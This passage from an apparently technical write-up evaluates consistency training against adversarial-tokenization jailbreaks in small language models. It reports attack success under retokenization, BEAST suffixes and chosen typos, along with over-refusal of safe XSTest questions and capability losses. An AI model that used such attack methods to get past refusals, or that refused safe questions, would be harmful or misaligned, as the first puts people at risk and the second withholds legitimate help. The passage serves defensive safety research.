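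Including *d*₀ keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting. Choosing the two worst tokenizations saves computation but had no detectable effect on robustness.

The prompts were a mixture of ordinary instructions and 320 harmful requests from AdvBench. The method needs no labels or model answers for them. The frozen copy already refuses harmful requests when they are tokenized canonically, and the trained copy learns to refuse them when they are split into tokens in other ways.

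The difference in step 3 can refer to the model's outputs or its hidden states. Output matching compares the probabilities for the next token at each position in the answer:

*D*_output = Σⱼ D_KL(frozen copy's probabilities at *j* ‖ trained copy's probabilities at *j*).

Representation matching compares hidden states instead, averaged over layers:

*D*_rep = average of |**h**_trained − **h**_frozen|² / |**h**_frozen|².

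One version compares them only at the end of the prompt and needs no answer. Another also compares them along the answer.

Representation matching penalizes changes to the final hidden state in every direction, while output matching puts little penalty on changes that hardly affect the next-token probabilities. For a small difference δ in the final hidden state, the output measure is approximately ½ δᵀGδ, where the matrix G gives weight to directions that change those probabilities.

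### Results on OLMo-2-7B

Wolf and colleagues searched for new adversarial tokenizations against each trained model, using 200 harmful requests that had not appeared in training. The last column shows how often each model refused the 250 questions in XSTest, which are safe but worded to resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Attack success | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
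| Canonical prompts only, own answers | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok, prompts and answers, few splits | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning on given answers, retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Output matching | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Representation matching, end of prompt | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Both kinds of consistency training stopped most attacks without noticeably increasing refusals of safe questions. Their results are too close to rank, since three runs of representation matching ranged from 1.0% to 8.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts, with standard answers and sample refusals, stopped as many attacks but reduced benchmark accuracy more. Its high refusal rate may be partly due to chance, because two further runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

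Output matching and representation matching both restored the refusal signal in its original direction in the hidden states, as intended. The original refusal probe had labelled only 31.7% of attacked requests as harmful, but it labelled 92.1% as harmful after output matching and 98.4% after representation matching.

StochasTok could match this protection with many more splits. At its highest splitting rate, attack success fell to 4.5%, but 42% of the tokens in the model's answers were non-canonical.

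### What the protection depends on

Shallow splits provide a weaker defence. When Wolf and colleagues replaced the random tokenizations with StochasTok's, which added only 28% more tokens, attack success after output matching rose from 2.0% to 16.5%. This fits Steger and colleagues' finding that a model needs training on a wide range of splits.

The training data must include both ordinary instructions and harmful requests. After output matching on ordinary instructions alone, attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time. That training removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between the hidden states of retokenized harmful requests and those of their canonical versions, but the refusal probe did hardly better than before. The remaining quarter evidently included much of what refusal depends on, so average distance is a poor guide to safety. After training on harmful requests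 alone, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

For output matching, many splits of a few prompts can't replace many different prompts. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using randomly sampled answers. They cut the number of distinct prompts to an eighth, which left 40 harmful requests, and in one run drew eight times as many splits per prompt to compensate.

| Distinct prompts | Splits per prompt | Attack success | Change on GSM8K |
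|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 2.2% | −7.5 points |
| One eighth | 8 | 6.0% | −15.9 points |
| One eighth | 64 | 20.6% | −25.9 points |

The extra splits made the results worse. They also cut the canonical prompt's share of the loss from a third to a seventeenth, which may have let the model's ordinary behaviour drift. But representation matching along the answer used the same loss weights, and attacks on it still succeeded less than 2% of the time in all three conditions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that output matching concentrates its changes on directions that other tasks also use, though they haven't tested this. Each condition was trained only once.

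### The cost in other abilities

Consistency training also worked against adversarial tokenization in two smaller models. The attack success rate fell from 32.0% to between 0.5% and 1.5% in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 38.5% to between 4.0% and 9.5% in Gemma-3-4B. However, these models lost more accuracy than the larger ones. The table shows the change, in percentage points, on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer.

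| Model | What the training matches | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | outputs | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | hidden states, end of prompt | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | hidden states, along the answer too | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | outputs | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | hidden states, end of prompt | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | hidden states, along the answer too | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
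| Gemma-3-4B | outputs | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | hidden states, end of prompt | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | hidden states, along the answer too | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

Matching hidden states only at the end of the prompt severely damaged the smaller models. Gemma's score on GSM8K fell from 74.5% to about 20%. After the same training, 24% of Llama's answers to canonical harmful requests were degenerate text, such as a single repeated token. Wolf and colleagues reasonably counted such answers as safe, but a model that produces them is not very useful. Matching them along the answer as well avoided most of this damage, perhaps because it also constrains what the model does after the prompt ends.

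After training, Llama also refused between 11.0% and 19.0% of the safe XSTest questions, depending on the method, up from 6.0%. Gemma did not refuse more of them, but 29% of its answers to them were degenerate after matching at the end of the prompt.

All three models are small, with three to seven billion parameters. The largest had the smallest losses, but three models from different families aren't enough to tell whether losses keep shrinking as models grow.

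### Other attacks and typos

An attacker who can't use retokenization may instead try an attack such as BEAST, which searches for 40 tokens of odd text to add to the end of a harmful request. The table shows how often BEAST succeeded.

| Model | Before training | Outputs | Hidden states, end of prompt | Hidden states, along the answer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% | 74.5% |
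| Gemma-3-4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% |

In OLMo and Gemma, two of the three methods made the model easier to attack this way. Matching at the end of the prompt was the only method that helped in all three models, but it also did the most damage to the smaller models' other abilities. A developer who tested only adversarial tokenization would miss both the increased vulnerability and the damage.

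Protection against random typos was much better. When eight random characters were replaced, the original OLMo gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 0.0% after output matching and 1.0% after representation matching at the end of the prompt, even though neither method trained on typos. The training data again had to include harmful requests, as the rate was 26.5% after training on ordinary instructions alone.

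The protection was much weaker against typos that an attacker had chosen. Attacks using these typos still succeeded on 36.5% to 46.7% of requests to OLMo after training, compared with 50.0% before. In Gemma, matching at the end of the prompt raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 15.5%.

Developers can also train on misspelled text. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) report that adding noise to the training data can make a model robust to that kind of noise. They trace much of the harm from typos to the tokenizer, because changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does. *TokSuite* (2025) likewise found that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable.

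### Models without a tokenizer

A byte-level model reads the bytes of a text directly, without merging them into longer tokens as byte-level BPE does. A stored text therefore has only one possible input sequence, so an attacker cannot choose an alternative tokenization. A typo still changes the input, but only where it occurs. Typing "hgus" for "hugs" swaps two bytes and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a BPE tokenizer may replace every token in the word.

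Experiments suggest that reading bytes instead of tokens helps models cope with noisy text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compared byte-level models with a token-based model of the Llama 3.2 design. Even minor character noise sharply reduced the token-based model's accuracy, and both byte-level models did much better. On text in capital letters, the best byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% and the token-based one scored 29.6%.

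The main drawback of byte-level models is longer input, since a seven-letter word becomes seven inputs instead of one or two. These models therefore usually group bytes into larger units inside the network. Sims and colleagues judged in 2025 that such designs were more complex than token-based models and still needed substantially more computation. The gap may be closing, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes one such design, the Byte Latent Transformer, as matching token-based models at scale.

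Byte-level models still need varied safety training. A misspelled harmful request is an unfamiliar sequence of bytes, and the model could understand it without refusing. The comparisons above measured accuracy, so they don't show whether byte-level models refuse such requests more reliably than models with tokenizers.
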